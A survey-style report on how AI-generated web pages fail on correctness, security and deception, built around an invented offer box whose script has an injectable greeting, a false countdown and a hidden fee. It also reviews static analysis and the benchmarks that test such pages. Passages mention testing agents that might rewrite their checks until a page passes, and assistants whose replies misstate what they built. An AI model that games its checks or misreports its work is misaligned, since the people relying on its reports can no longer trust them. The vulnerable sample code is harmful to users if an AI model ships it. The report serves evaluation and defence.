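# Security, correctness and deception risks in executable AI-generated web pages

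## How a browser runs an AI-generated page

Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write working web pages as well as text. A person who asks for a loan calculator, a quiz or a small online shop can get a page with buttons and form fields that runs as soon as it opens. Such a page is a computer program, and its user does not see most of the code.

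In this report, an artefact is a self-contained page, widget or small application that a language model has written and that runs in a browser. The Tencent Hunyuan Team's *ArtifactsBench* (2025), a set of 1,825 tasks for testing how well models produce artefacts, defines them similarly, as self-contained, executable units that a model generates and that combine code, visuals and interaction. Anthropic's *What are artifacts and how do I use them?* uses the word more loosely, for anything its model Claude makes that a user would show to someone, including slide decks and documents. This broader group also includes single-page websites, dashboards and small interactive tools, which are artefacts in this report's sense.

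An artefact usually combines three languages. HTML supplies the text, buttons and other elements of the page, and CSS sets their appearance; together they are the markup. The script is written in JavaScript and can change the content, respond to the user and contact other computers. An auditor who reads only the markup may therefore learn little about what the page will do.

### Where people meet artefacts

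Chat products display artefacts inside the conversation or next to it. Claude opens them in a window beside the chat, where the user can edit and share them. OpenAI's *Working with writing blocks and code blocks in ChatGPT* describes a Preview button that shows HTML pages and components for React, a JavaScript library for building interfaces. The preview runs in a sandbox, which restricts its access to other pages, data and networks. ChatGPT may ask for permission before the preview connects to anything outside.

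Application builders such as Lovable, v0 and Replit specialise in making whole sites and apps from a description. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, studied how people without programming skills use builders and chat products to make websites, a practice called vibe coding. They reviewed 63 academic and informal sources, and the lead author spent a week making sites with six tools. The output was typically self-contained code, either HTML, CSS and JavaScript or React components. The user looked at the rendered page, compared it with what they had in mind, and asked for changes in plain language, a process that doesn't require anyone to read the script.

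OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites* describes AI-generated websites and lightweight apps that can each store up to 10 GB in a database and take payments through an outside processor. A new site is private by default, but its owner can open it to anyone on the internet if the account allows public sites.

Other interfaces are generated only when someone asks a question. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that produces an interface for its answer along with the content, instead of the usual wall of text. Google Research's *Generative UI* presented the same idea as a feature of the Gemini app and of AI Mode, the chat-style tab of Google Search. By August 2026 the feature was available worldwide in English in AI Mode, and Google had begun adding it to AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of search results (Verma, 2026, *5 new ways to level up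 your learning with Search*). In one of Verma's examples, a user with an interactive pH scale can ask to see citrus fruits on it, and AI Mode makes a new tool for that question. Because such a page is generated on request, no human reviewer can check it before the user sees it.

OpenAI introduced its own version, Intelligent UI, on 7 October 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list calculators, bill splitters and games among the things it can place in a conversation. Gemini writes the code of an interactive tool on the spot, while ChatGPT assembles ready-made parts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Generative UI Could Turn Google Into Your Booking.com* (2026). ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Smarter And Interactive With An Intelligent UI* (2026) quoted OpenAI on a library of components that leaves the model "room to decide how the pieces fit together". This approach leaves less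 of the script to the model, but the model can still arrange sound components in a misleading way.

AI-generated interfaces could reach a very large audience. OpenAI says more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, according to Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 6 to all ChatGPT users with ‘Intelligent UI’*. Google's AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode had over 1 billion, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Generated Interfaces Could Compete With Tool Pages* (2026). These figures include everyone who uses the products, and Search Engine Journal noted that it was still unclear in October 2026 how many of them use a generated interface.

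Users seem to like AI-generated pages. In a test by Leviathan and colleagues, summarised by Search Engine Journal, participants preferred the generated interface to the top search result in 90% of comparisons on the main set of prompts. When the generated interface was compared with websites that people had custom-built for the same prompts, participants preferred the custom-built site in 50% of comparisons and the generated interface in 35.3%. These preferences are weak evidence that a page's calculations are correct or that it is fair to its users.

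### The offer box

Take an invented case. A shop owner asks a model for a box that offers two goods at a special price, greets the visitor by name, counts down ten minutes, and lets the visitor remove an item or check out. The model returns this:

```html
<p id="hello"></p>
<p>Offer ends in <span id="clock">10:00</span></p>
<ul>
  <li>Desk lamp $30 <button class="remove">Remove</button></li>
  <li>Notebook $12 <button class="remove">Remove</button></li>
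</ul>
<p>Total: $<span id="total">42.00</span></p>
<button id="checkout">Checkout</button>

<script>
const get = id => document.getElementById(id);

const visitor = new URLSearchParams(location.search).get("name") || "you";
get("hello").innerHTML = "A special offer for " + visitor;

document.querySelectorAll(".remove").forEach(button => {
  button.onclick = () => button.parentElement.remove();
});

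let seconds = 600;
setInterval(() => {
  seconds = Math.max(0, seconds - 1);
  get("clock").textContent =
    Math.floor(seconds / 60) + ":" + String(seconds % 60).padStart(2, "0");
}, 1000);

get("checkout").onclick = () => {
  get("total").textContent = (42 + 4.99).toFixed(2);
};
</script>
```

The box looks finished, and every button does something. It has four faults:

- Remove deletes an item from the list but leaves the total at $42.00.
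- The script takes a name from the web address and inserts it as HTML, so the browser treats whatever stands there as part of the page's code.
- The countdown starts again from ten minutes whenever the page reloads.
- Pressing Checkout adds a $4.99 fee that the page has not mentioned before.

### From markup to a running page

When someone opens the offer box, the browser receives the code as text and reads it from the top. It turns each HTML element into an object and arranges the objects in a tree, where the list contains two items and each item contains some text and a button. This tree is the DOM (Document Object Model), the browser's live model of the page. The browser uses the DOM and any CSS to work out where to draw each element and how it should look. At this stage the DOM holds what the markup specifies: a clock at 10:00, a total of $42.00 and an empty paragraph at the top.

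The browser reaches the script last and runs it immediately. The script looks for a name in the web address and puts a greeting into the empty paragraph. If the address ends in `?name=Ana`, the visitor reads "A special offer for Ana". The script also sets the countdown to 600 seconds, starts a timer, and attaches one function to each Remove button and another to Checkout. Each function runs only when the visitor clicks its button, so a visitor who opens the page and leaves without clicking never triggers the line that deletes an item or the line that adds the fee.

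From then on, the page changes in response to events. The browser runs the matching piece of script for each event, one piece at a time, and then redraws whatever has changed. A click on Remove deletes the item from the DOM. About once a second, the timer subtracts one from the countdown and rewrites the clock. The original code doesn't change, so someone who removes the lamp will still find it in the page's source.

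A reload discards the DOM and the script's variables and runs the code again from the start. The clock returns to ten minutes because the script sets it to 600 seconds and nothing in the offer box records when the visitor first arrived. To keep data across reloads, a script has to write it to the browser's storage or send it to a server. Claude's artifacts, for example, can store up to 100 MB by default, according to Anthropic. The artifact's builder decides whether each person's data stays private or all users share the same data.

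A reply from the network is another kind of event. The script sends a request and keeps running. When the reply arrives, a function runs and may rewrite any part of the page. The page's content then depends on data from outside its code. Claude's artifacts can read from and write to services such as Slack and Google Calendar once the user has approved the connection. They can also call Claude while they run, in which case part of the content is text that the model generates in response to what the visitor has just typed. That text can't be fully predicted from the page's code.

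React pages rely even more on the script. Their HTML may be little more than an empty container that the script fills with every heading, price and button after the page loads.

### Reading the code and running it

A static markup audit checks the HTML and CSS, or a single rendered image of the page, without interacting with the page or reading its script. In the offer box, it would find two prices that add up to the total shown, a clock and some clearly labelled buttons.

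In static code analysis, a program, a model or a person inspects the script's source without running it. A careful programmer could find all four faults in the offer box this way, because the script is short and depends on almost nothing outside itself. Scripts with hundreds of lines, stored data and network replies are much harder to follow just by reading them.

Dynamic testing means running the artefact, interacting with it and recording what happens. The tests can be quite simple. For example, OpenAI advises people who make ChatGPT Sites to test them by leaving required fields blank, running a search that has no matches, and submitting a sample entry, then reloading the page to see whether the entry is still there. *ArtifactsBench* automates the work with a program that operates each page and takes screenshots before, during and after the interaction. A language model, called the judge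 model, then scores the result using the screenshots and the full answer, including code, from the model being tested.

Researchers often combine these methods. In *EVOGENUI-BENCH*, Peng, Xia and colleagues (2026) ran generated interfaces in a browser and collected the final DOM, screenshots, information about the source code and logs of what happened. One reason they give for this design is that static code analysis alone cannot reliably evaluate open-ended interfaces, since a page can build without an error and still have broken controls or show outdated values. They do not quantify how much static analysis misses.

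### Correctness, security and deception

An artefact is incorrect if it does not do what its maker asked for, insecure if it lets someone cause harm, and deceptive if it misleads its user. In the offer box, the unchanged total is a correctness failure and the name inserted as HTML is a security failure. The restarting countdown and the late fee are deceptive designs, or dark patterns, which are interface choices that steer users against their interests by misleading, pressuring or obstructing them.

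Researchers have found mistakes like the unchanged total when testing current models. Peng and colleagues call such a total derived state, meaning a value that the page computes from other values and has to update when they change. They gave eight models 150 tasks, each made up of a request for an interface and four successive revisions to it. In the tasks about interactive tools, failures centred on derived state that did not update and controls that the model had not properly connected to an action. The best performer, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 74.9% of the steps across all tasks, but passed all five steps in only 37.3% of tasks.

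A page can have any one of these problems without the other two. If only the Remove button in the offer box is left unrepaired, the page is secure and not designed to mislead, but it adds up wrongly. If only the greeting is left unrepaired, the box works correctly and doesn't mislead visitors, but an attacker can exploit it by sending a visitor a link with code in place of the name. If only the countdown is left unrepaired, the page can be secure and do what its owner wanted, but it shows every visitor a deadline that does not exist.

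The categories overlap somewhat. If the total stays at $42.00 after a buyer removes a lamp, the buyer may pay for the lamp anyway and would find it hard to tell the error from a trick. It counts as a correctness failure because nobody who asks for a Remove button in good faith wants it to leave the total unchanged.

The harder cases arise because the person who requests a page is often not the person who uses it. Suppose the shop owner asked for a ten-minute clock that restarts on every visit. A tester who compares the page with the owner's instructions will find nothing wrong, yet the clock misleads the visitor. This can happen without anyone intending it. The owner may have asked only for "a countdown", with no preference about what happens after a reload, and the model generated a script that restarts the clock.

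## What an audit of the markup cannot see

A static markup audit covers the offer box only as it stands before the script runs. Later behaviour can escape the audit in several ways:

- The script creates content. The greeting in the offer box is only an empty paragraph in the HTML.
- The page changes after an action. The $4.99 fee appears when the visitor presses Checkout.
- The page changes over time. The clock runs down to 0:00, and then the offer stays exactly as it was.
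- The page depends on stored data or on the visitor's device. A script can show a higher price to someone who has visited before, or to someone with a particular phone.
- The page fetches content from elsewhere. An artefact that lists a user's appointments gets them from Google Calendar after it opens.

Accessibility researchers have studied this gap because a page that seems fine when it loads can become unusable for a blind visitor after one key press. *Flow-A11y* (Fliti, Kokorina and colleagues, 2026) describes a park search on the US National Park Service website. When the page loads, an automatic checker can confirm that the search form has a label and that the text has enough contrast. It can't tell whether a keyboard user can move through the results in a sensible order, because the results don't exist until someone searches. The paper lists several criteria in the international accessibility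 guidelines that nobody can judge from a static page, including those on time limits and status messages.

Ge, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared static and interactive checkers in *A11yLTLNav*, using 31 websites that a coding agent had generated as copies of real sites. Two static checkers found 17 and 34 confirmed failures. A program that pressed keys at random and checked each result against a set of rules found 274. On one site, a button that lowered a quantity from two to one also made the page lose track of which control the user was on. The comparison favours the interactive program, because the study was about navigation, which static checkers are not mainly built to test, and they examined only the first page of each site. Even so, most of the failures the interactive program found depended on what the page did after a key press.

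### Artefacts that call a model while they run

Some artefacts get part of their content from a language model each time someone uses them. Anthropic's *Turn ideas into interactive AI-powered apps*, from June 2025, gives the example of flashcards. Claude could already make a set of cards on one topic, and an auditor could read every card in the file. With the new feature, Claude could instead make an app that generates cards on a topic the user chooses, so the cards aren't in the app's file.

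The software developer Simon Willison described how this worked at launch. The script combined the user's input with fixed instructions, sent the result to Claude as a prompt, and received text to put on the page. Willison made a translation app with a one-sentence request, then asked it to translate a line about pelicans into Spanish. The Spanish text came from Claude's reply and was not in the app's code. The app also showed a green "high confidence" label next to the translation. A screenshot can't show whether that label depends on the reply or always appears. Reading the script could settle this, but not whether the confidence is justified.

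An auditor who reads the script can also see how the page uses the reply. If the script inserts it as plain text, a bad reply can mislead the user but can't change how the page works, as it could if the script inserted it as HTML or ran it as code. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, showed in January 2026 how a page with no malicious code of its own could become a phishing page by running code from a language model's replies.

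According to Anthropic, a new artefact shows a permission prompt the first time it tries to use Claude. The user therefore at least knows that the page will call a model.

### What reading the script adds

The offer box doesn't call a model, and all of its code is in one short file. The table shows where an auditor could find each of its four faults.

| Fault | In the markup | In the script source | In a test run |
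|---|---|---|---|
| Remove leaves the total at $42.00 | No | Yes: the function deletes the item and does nothing else | Yes, after a click on Remove |
| The visitor's name goes in as HTML | No | Yes: the script passes text from the web address to `innerHTML` | Only if the tester puts HTML in the name |
| The countdown restarts | Only a hint: the HTML contains a fixed 10:00 | Yes: the count starts at 600 on every load and the script never stores it | Yes, after a reload |
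| Checkout adds a fee | No | Yes: the function adds 4.99 | Yes, after a click on Checkout |

All four faults are in the script, so an audit that examines only the markup misses them. The largest audit of deceptive design in generated pages excluded JavaScript, so it would have missed them too.

A test run reveals the faults only if the tester tries the right inputs and actions. Someone who opens the page with `?name=Ana` sees an ordinary greeting. With `?name=<b>Ana</b>`, the name appears in bold, which shows that the browser is treating it as code. A tester might easily miss that a visitor who has removed both items still sees a total of $46.99, but the source shows that Checkout always adds the fee to 42.

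Some relevant facts are not in the file. An auditor can see from the script that the countdown clock restarts and that nothing happens when it reaches zero, but would have to ask the shop whether it plans to withdraw the offer.

Reading the code is also harder when a page has many states. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes a judge model that scores pages from their source code and screenshots. Detailed scoring criteria brought its scores closer to those of human evaluators, but it still had trouble verifying form validation, movement between pages and features that depend on earlier actions. Screenshots did not solve this, because each shows the page at a single moment and leaves out menus or dialogs that open only after a click.

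In *WebCompass*, Lei, Che and colleagues (2026) matched their evaluation method to the task. When a model had edited or repaired an existing site, a judge model compared the code changes and the screenshots from before and after. When a model had built a whole site, an agent opened it in a browser and tried it out, because its correctness often depends on what happens over several steps. Their choice suggests that reading the code works best when the change is small and the auditor knows what the change should do.

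### Why no analyser can answer every question

There is also a mathematical limit on what any program can learn by analysing other programs. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a page will ever show a fee, and the script ends like this:

```js
mystery();
addFee();
```

If `mystery` doesn't add a fee itself, the fee appears only if `mystery` finishes. An analyser that always predicted the fee correctly could therefore tell whether any program will finish or run forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, a programmer could write a second program that runs the first on its own code and then does the opposite of what the first predicts.

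Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem states that if a yes-or-no question about what programs do has different answers for different programs, no analyser can answer it correctly for every program. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. An analyser can therefore always find out whether a script contains the word `innerHTML`, but not always whether an attacker's text will reach that line.

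The theorem is about all possible programs, but many individual programs, including the offer box, are easy to analyse. An analyser may also return "possibly". Its designers must then choose between reporting everything that might happen, which raises more false alarms, and reporting only what the analyser can trace reliably, which misses more faults.

### Why JavaScript is hard to analyse

To follow a script, an analyser usually builds a call graph, a map of which functions can call one another. If a call is missing from the graph, the analyser may treat the called function as unused and miss a fault inside it. Several features of JavaScript make calls hard to find.

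A script can choose which function to call while it is running. *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs* (Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a script joins "My" and "Phone" and calls the function stored under the resulting name. A person can work out that name at a glance, but in real programs it may come from a loop, another function or user input.

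*Reducing Static Analysis Unsoundness with Approximate Interpretation* (Laursen, Xu and Møller, 2024) describes two ways analysers can handle such calls. They can assume that the name could be anything, which produces so many possible calls that the results for a large program may be useless. Or they can ignore the call, as most leading JavaScript analysers do, which keeps the analysis fast but leaves the map of the program's calls incomplete.

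JavaScript can also run text as code. A script can assemble a string from several pieces, or receive one over the network, and run it with a command such as `eval`. If the string arrives over the network, an analyser cannot inspect it beforehand.

Chakraborty and colleagues studied a to-do list written with React that had 383 lines of its own code and 24,472 lines of framework and library code. Many of the app's functions run only when the library calls them, so an analyser that can't follow the library may fail to follow the app too. Laursen and colleagues give the example of a seven-line web server that uses the Express library. The server calls a function named `get`, but no line in the library defines a function by that name. Express creates it in a loop over a list of names, and another package then copies it to where the server can use it.

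Chakraborty and colleagues measured how many function calls static analysis misses. They took ten versions of the same to-do app, most of them built with different frameworks, and recorded which functions called which while a test script used each app. In nine of the ten, the test ran at least 97% of the app's own statements. They then compared the recorded calls with the call graphs from two versions of a static analyser. The version that did little to track functions passed between parts of the program found 37% of the recorded calls on average, and the more thorough version found 76%. Of the calls the thorough version missed, 70% involved names that the script had computed and 10% involved code built from strings.

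The thorough version also predicted many calls that did not happen. Fewer than 5% of the calls it predicted for the React app were correct. The researchers did not claim that their results would hold for other kinds of web application.

Laursen and colleagues found a similar average of 75.9% on 36 projects for Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside the browser. They raised it to 88.1% by first running parts of the code to see which names it produced. *Call Me Maybe* (Bhuiyan, Pellegrino and colleagues, 2025) reports that CodeQL, a popular analyser, could not identify the function being called at 60% of the places where a call occurred. The test used JavaScript libraries and counted places in the code, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

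The share of faults that static analysis misses in artefacts may differ from a quarter, because a missing call matters only if it hides a fault, and a short artefact in plain JavaScript should be much easier to follow than an app built on a large framework. The figures also come from conventional analysers. An auditor can now give the script to a language model, which may recognise patterns that those analysers skip, but none of these three studies tested that.

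Users of an analyser may not realise it has missed something. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) studied three analysers for Java, not JavaScript, and found that none gave a warning when it reached code it couldn't analyse. The researchers added warnings, which flagged between 74% and 92% of the gaps in programs not used to develop the warnings. They also had a coding agent rewrite programs to avoid the patterns that caused the gaps, and it removed 30 of 47 while keeping the programs working.

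Something similar might work for artefacts. A model has to write the script anyway, so the company that runs the product could instruct the model to avoid `eval` and computed function names. The resulting pages would be easier to check.

### Where reading works better than running

Static code analysis is cheap and repeatable. A conventional analyser gives the same result each time it reads the same file, and nobody has to work out which buttons to press. It can also examine code that a test never reaches. Suppose a shop page contains this line:

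```js
if (new Date().getMonth() === 11) addFee();
```

JavaScript counts months from zero, so the page adds the fee only in December. A tester could press every button in June without seeing the fee, but someone reading the script would only have to notice one line. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar but harmless case in one of their to-do apps, where their test never reached some of the code because it would run only if a person used the app and then restarted it offline.

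A test run provides evidence only about the actions taken during it. Ge and colleagues ran their program three times on each website, for half an hour each time. The runs found 274, 269 and 257 confirmed failures, but together they found 424 different ones. Even the best run found less than two thirds of these, and further runs might have found others.

Someone reading a page's code may also give it credit for a function that no user can reach, as *WebCraftBench* (2026) points out, and a vulnerability scanner may flag a line that no attacker can exploit. Reading the code and running the page work well together. For example, someone who finds the December line can set the computer's clock to December, run the page again and see what the customer would see.

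### Auditing a sample and checking a page

A company can test one ordinary program and give everyone the same copy, but a language model may write a different page for each person. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) notes that applications made by AI agents can differ in structure, labels and navigation from one run to the next. Researchers therefore often study a sample of pages, which can reveal a lot about a model but not whether a particular page is safe.

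Suppose an auditor asks a model for 300 shop pages and finds a restarting countdown in 30 of them. The auditor can estimate that the model does this about 10% of the time, give or take 3 or 4 percentage points, for requests like those in the sample. This would help the model's developer decide what to fix, or a regulator compare models. But a customer who opens another page from the same model would know only that it has about a one in ten chance of showing a false deadline, and someone would have to check that page to find out whether it does.

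An audit can also miss a fault because none of the sampled pages has it. If 1% of a model's pages had a particular fault, the chance of finding none in a random sample of 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. An auditor who found none could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 1%, but a rate of 0.5% would be quite possible, which would mean 5,000 faulty pages in a million.

The estimate also depends on the requests the auditor gives the models. Lei and colleagues found that everyday requests were often vague and led different models to make very different pages. To make scoring easier, they had a language model expand each vague request into a detailed design document. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but the pages may be less like those ordinary users receive.

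Checking a page once isn't enough if the user then asks for changes. In tests by Peng and colleagues, when one version of an interface passed, the next revision passed only 66.5% of the time across all eight models. The figure fell to 52.4% for interfaces that worked with external data. Some of the failed revisions broke a feature that had worked before, while others failed only on the change the user had asked for.

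Checking every version of every page can delay the answer someone is waiting for. Ge and colleagues' half-hour runs would be far too slow for an interface that a search engine generates on request. A quick static check of the script is more practical before the page appears, and longer tests could be kept for pages that many people will use. If the page calls a model while it runs, the product would also need to check the model's replies as they arrive.

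## Testing generated pages with scripts, screenshots and browser agents

A longer test needs something to operate the page and something to decide whether the page behaved correctly. Bian, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *You Don't Know Until You Click*, describe a process that most current tools follow in some form:

(request, code) → test cases → trace → score

The tester works out test cases from the request and the code, carries them out on the running page, and records what happens in a trace. A judge then reads the trace and gives a score. The judge may be a person, an ordinary program or a model.

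One test case for the offer box could be to remove the lamp and check that the total falls from $42.00 to $12.00. The trace would show a click on Remove and a total still at $42.00, so the judge would fail the page. The requirement that the total equal the sum of the remaining items' prices is a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether observed behaviour is correct.

Most tools take their oracles from the request, which helps them find missing or broken functions, but they can easily miss something that isn't in the request. The shop owner didn't ask for a fee, so tests based on the request might not check what happens to the price at Checkout.

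Writing good test cases takes a lot of work. *JoyFrontBench* (2026) has 100 specifications, based on interviews with more than 30 engineers and data analysts at the Chinese retailer JD.com, and divides them into 2,596 criteria. Two reviewers independently checked that every requirement followed clearly from the specification, that no criterion combined two things that could fail separately, and that every check could produce observable evidence. The rule about the total would pass this review, but "The cart works properly" would not.

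### Fixed scripts

The simplest way to operate a page is with a script written in advance. *FrontendBench*, by Zhu and colleagues (2025), does this with 148 pairs of prompts and tests. The tests use Puppeteer, a library for controlling a browser from code, according to *Asuka-Bench* (2026). A Puppeteer test for the offer box might look like this:

```js
await page.click("li:first-child .remove");
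const total = await page.$eval("#total", e => e.textContent);
assert.equal(total, "12.00");
```

The first line clicks the lamp's Remove button, the second reads the total, and the third checks it. Such a test runs quickly and takes little compute, and anyone can see exactly what it checks. The test verdicts in *FrontendBench* matched those of human experts about 90% of the time.

The script's weakness is its selectors, `.remove` and `#total`, which tell the browser which elements to find but fit only one version of the page. Another model might name the total `cart-sum` or use a bin icon instead of the Remove button. The script would then stop with an error and fail a page that works. Bian and colleagues call scripted tests brittle because generated applications vary so much in layout and in the steps a user has to take.

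A tester could avoid this by telling the model which names to use, but ordinary users don't write requests that way. Testers can also write tests that depend less on the details of the code. *HTMLCure* (2026) describes HTMLBench, which has 400 prompts and a fixed set of 6,000 browser tests. According to *WebWorld* (2026), these tests don't rely on framework-specific selectors or assumptions about hidden source code. They click, type, hover and resize the window, then check, for example, whether an element is visible or the screenshot has changed.

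Looser checks work on more pages but can also miss more faults. If a test required only that the screenshot change after a click on Remove, the offer box would pass, because the lamp disappears from the list.

*I-WebGenBench* (2026) uses a very general check of this kind on interactive applications based on scientific papers. Its program lists every control on a page, operates each one and looks for any change in the DOM. This revealed many applications that built without errors but did not respond to the user, mainly because the code linking controls to actions was missing. The method is good at finding buttons that do nothing, but it doesn't check whether the other buttons do the right thing, so both Remove and Checkout in the offer box would pass.

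### Screenshots taken in stages

Screenshots let a judge model assess a page without needing the names of its elements. The judge in *ArtifactsBench* receives the code and the three screenshots described earlier, and scores them against a ten-item checklist for the task. A language model drafted the checklists and people refined them. Five items cover what a user sees and experiences, and the other five cover the code, including its logic and how well it handles unexpected input.

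A preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average score in the 2025 results, 57.01 out of 100. Models scored lowest on the tasks that required the most interaction. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

Three images can't show much of a long interaction. *ArtifactsBench* acknowledges in its appendix that they may miss faults in multi-step workflows or game physics. For the offer box, they might show the clock at three different times, but not that it restarts after a reload. The judge could still find that fault by reading the script.

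*ArtifactsBench* runs each page and gives its judge images of the result. Bian and colleagues are therefore wrong to call it a typical example of scoring by static code analysis, an approach they say can't detect problems that appear only when a page runs. They are right that the judge can't try another button when something looks suspicious, and that it relies heavily on the code. In *Cookie-Bench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) more accurately describe *ArtifactsBench* as a dynamic test with actions fixed in advance.

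### Browser agents with a list of tests

A browser agent is a language model that operates a browser by clicking, typing and reading the result. It can follow an instruction such as "remove the lamp and check the total" without selectors, because it looks for the button itself.

*WebGen-Bench* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a browser agent, WebVoyager, to test websites generated from 101 requests. Its 647 test cases cover the functions in each request. GPT-4o wrote them in plain language and people checked them. The best existing system in the original study, the coding tool Bolt.diy with the model DeepSeek-R1, passed 27.8% of the tests. A smaller model that Lu and colleagues trained for the task passed 38.2%.

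Researchers still use *WebGen-Bench*, but with different testers. *WebGen-Agent* (2025) uses Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open model that can read images, for functional testing. *WebViSE* (2026) uses Seed2.0 Lite to operate the pages and GPT-5.4 to score them. A higher score in 2026 may therefore reflect a better website, a better tester or both.

*MiniAppBench*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), has 500 tasks for small applications that must follow real-world principles as well as respond to clicks. A simulation of moving molecules, for example, should get the physics right. Each task has a checklist covering the user's intention, the page as it first appears, and its behaviour. The benchmark's *MiniApp Leaderboard* publishes the checklists for 100 tasks and hides those for the other 400 so that developers can't train models to match them.

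Bian and colleagues built an agent, AppEvalPilot, that writes its own tests. Their framework, RealDevWorld, contains 194 software tasks, each with a description, a list of features and sometimes files such as images or data. AppEvalPilot uses the feature list to write about 15 to 20 test cases for each application. It reads screenshots and the accessibility tree (a description of the page's elements that browsers provide for screen readers), then operates the application with a simulated mouse and keyboard. It marks each test as pass, fail or uncertain, and takes about nine minutes per application.

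Running an application can considerably change a judgement about it. On 54 of the tasks, a language model that read only the code gave applications from the builder Bolt an average score of 0.69 and those from Lovable 0.58. AppEvalPilot, which runs the applications, reversed the order, with 0.54 for Bolt and 0.74 for Lovable. Both builders have changed since 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of their current quality.

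### Agents that write code to check the page

Clicking on a page may not be enough to show whether its data are correct, so Lei and colleagues let the testing agent in *WebCompass*, Anthropic's Claude Code, both operate the page in a browser and write JavaScript tests to run there. For the offer box, the agent could click Remove, then write a few lines of code that add up the remaining prices and compare the sum with the total.

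An agent that writes its own tests might adjust them until the page passes. In *WebCompass*, a language model first writes a checklist with the expected result of each action, and the agent can't change the checklist afterwards. For example, if a test fails because the element showing the total has an unexpected name, the agent may change the selector but not the expected total of $12.00. The system discards any score not supported by a screenshot, test result or browser log.

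Lei and colleagues combine the checklist scores with a harmonic mean, which penalises a page heavily for failing one item:

score = n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

Here n is the number of items and each r is the fraction of the available points that the page earned on one item. If an item earns nothing, the formula counts it as one point to avoid dividing by zero. If a page has ten items worth ten points each, and gets full marks on nine and none on the other, its score is 10 / (9 + 10), or about 53%. An ordinary average would give 90%. The lower figure seems more sensible for a shop where everything works except the payment button.

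In the results from April 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on whether generated sites did what the request specified, with 68.95 out of 100. GPT-5.2 scored 60.22 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 55.76. Scores varied widely with difficulty. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 89.83 on easy requests and 37.64 on hard ones. The most common fault was a missing feature.

### Agents that explore without a checklist

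*Cookie-Bench*, by Yang and colleagues, gives its agent even more freedom, with no list of tests for any of its 1,000 requests. A judge model first looks at the page as it loads and gives provisional scores for function and appearance. An agent then decides what to try, while the system records video, sound and screenshots. After the agent finishes, the judge reviews all the evidence and sets the final scores.

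In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a Super Mario game. The code contained all the expected mechanics, and the provisional score for function was 8.0. When the agent played the game, the video showed a fault that the first inspection had missed, which was that the character couldn't jump far enough to cross the first gap. The judge lowered the score to 7.0, which still seems high for a game that can't be played past that point. A single overall score can hide a failure like this, whereas the harmonic mean in *WebCompass* would lower the score sharply.

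Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall score among 13 models, with 83.3 for React applications and 84.2 for pages in a single HTML file. The lowest scores were 61.3 and 63.1, respectively. Several models did better with a single file, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 73.5 that way and 64.9 with React.

An agent that explores freely may find faults nobody thought to put on a checklist. It may also overlook an important function, and two agents may explore the same page differently. Free exploration is therefore better for finding unexpected problems than for confirming that a page meets every requirement.

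### Comparing the page with the assistant's reply

When a model makes or changes a page, it usually also tells the user what it has done. The user may believe this without checking, so a false statement can cause trouble even if the page looks fine. Peng and colleagues test for this in *EvoGenUI-Bench*. Their judge scores each version of a page on presentation, function and alignment. Alignment here means that the assistant's reply, the code, the visible page and the logs are consistent. A version passes only if it scores at least 4 on all three.

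Claude Opus 4.7 had the best overall results, but GPT-5.5 did slightly better when pages worked with external data, passing 62.8% of steps compared with 61.2% for Claude. Peng and colleagues sorted 2,750 failures from all eight models by their main cause. Values that did not update accounted for 586 of them and unconnected controls for 460.

One of the failures was a page for testing how well a drone handles wind. Claude Opus 4.7 built a button labelled "Run Gust Test", fields for target values, and badges that showed whether the drone had passed. The agent changed one of the drone's control settings three times, but the test results stayed the same, including a settling time of exactly 10.00 seconds. The judge gave the page 5 for presentation, 4 for alignment and 3 for execution. The page failed only because the agent ran the test several times, which exposed the fault.

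The alignment score comes closer than most functional tests to checking whether a page is deceptive. If an assistant told the shop owner that the offer ends after ten minutes, a tester could show this was false by waiting. If it said only that it had added a ten-minute countdown, the statement would be true and the page could pass, even though the offer would not end with the countdown. The score therefore protects the person who asked for the page more than its visitors.

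### When the tester fails

An agent that can't find a button may report that the page doesn't have one. Bian and colleagues provide some evidence of how much this matters. They had several agents test 49 applications built with Lovable, and people who checked the same test cases by hand found that 65% passed. WebVoyager marked only 35% as passing when it ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and 60% when it ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

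This casts some doubt on the low 2025 *WebGen-Bench* scores, since *WebGen-Agent* used the same Qwen model for its functional tests. The websites were probably not very good, but the tester may have scored them too low.

An average can also be nearly right when many individual verdicts are wrong. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, WebVoyager's pass rate was only five points below the human figure, but 26% of its verdicts were wrong. It failed some working functions and passed some broken ones, so the errors partly cancelled out in the average. These errors matter most to someone who wants to know whether one particular page works.

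Better agents do not necessarily err in the same direction as weaker ones. AppEvalPilot was 92% accurate and passed 74% of the cases, nine percentage points more than people did. Most of its errors therefore seem to have been in passing things that did not work.

The software around the agent can fail too. Yang and colleagues examined pages that had failed to install and found that all 856 failures among the single-file HTML pages were timeouts in their own testing system. Among the React applications, 79% of the failures came from problems such as two programs trying to use the same network port, and the other 21% were real errors in the generated code.

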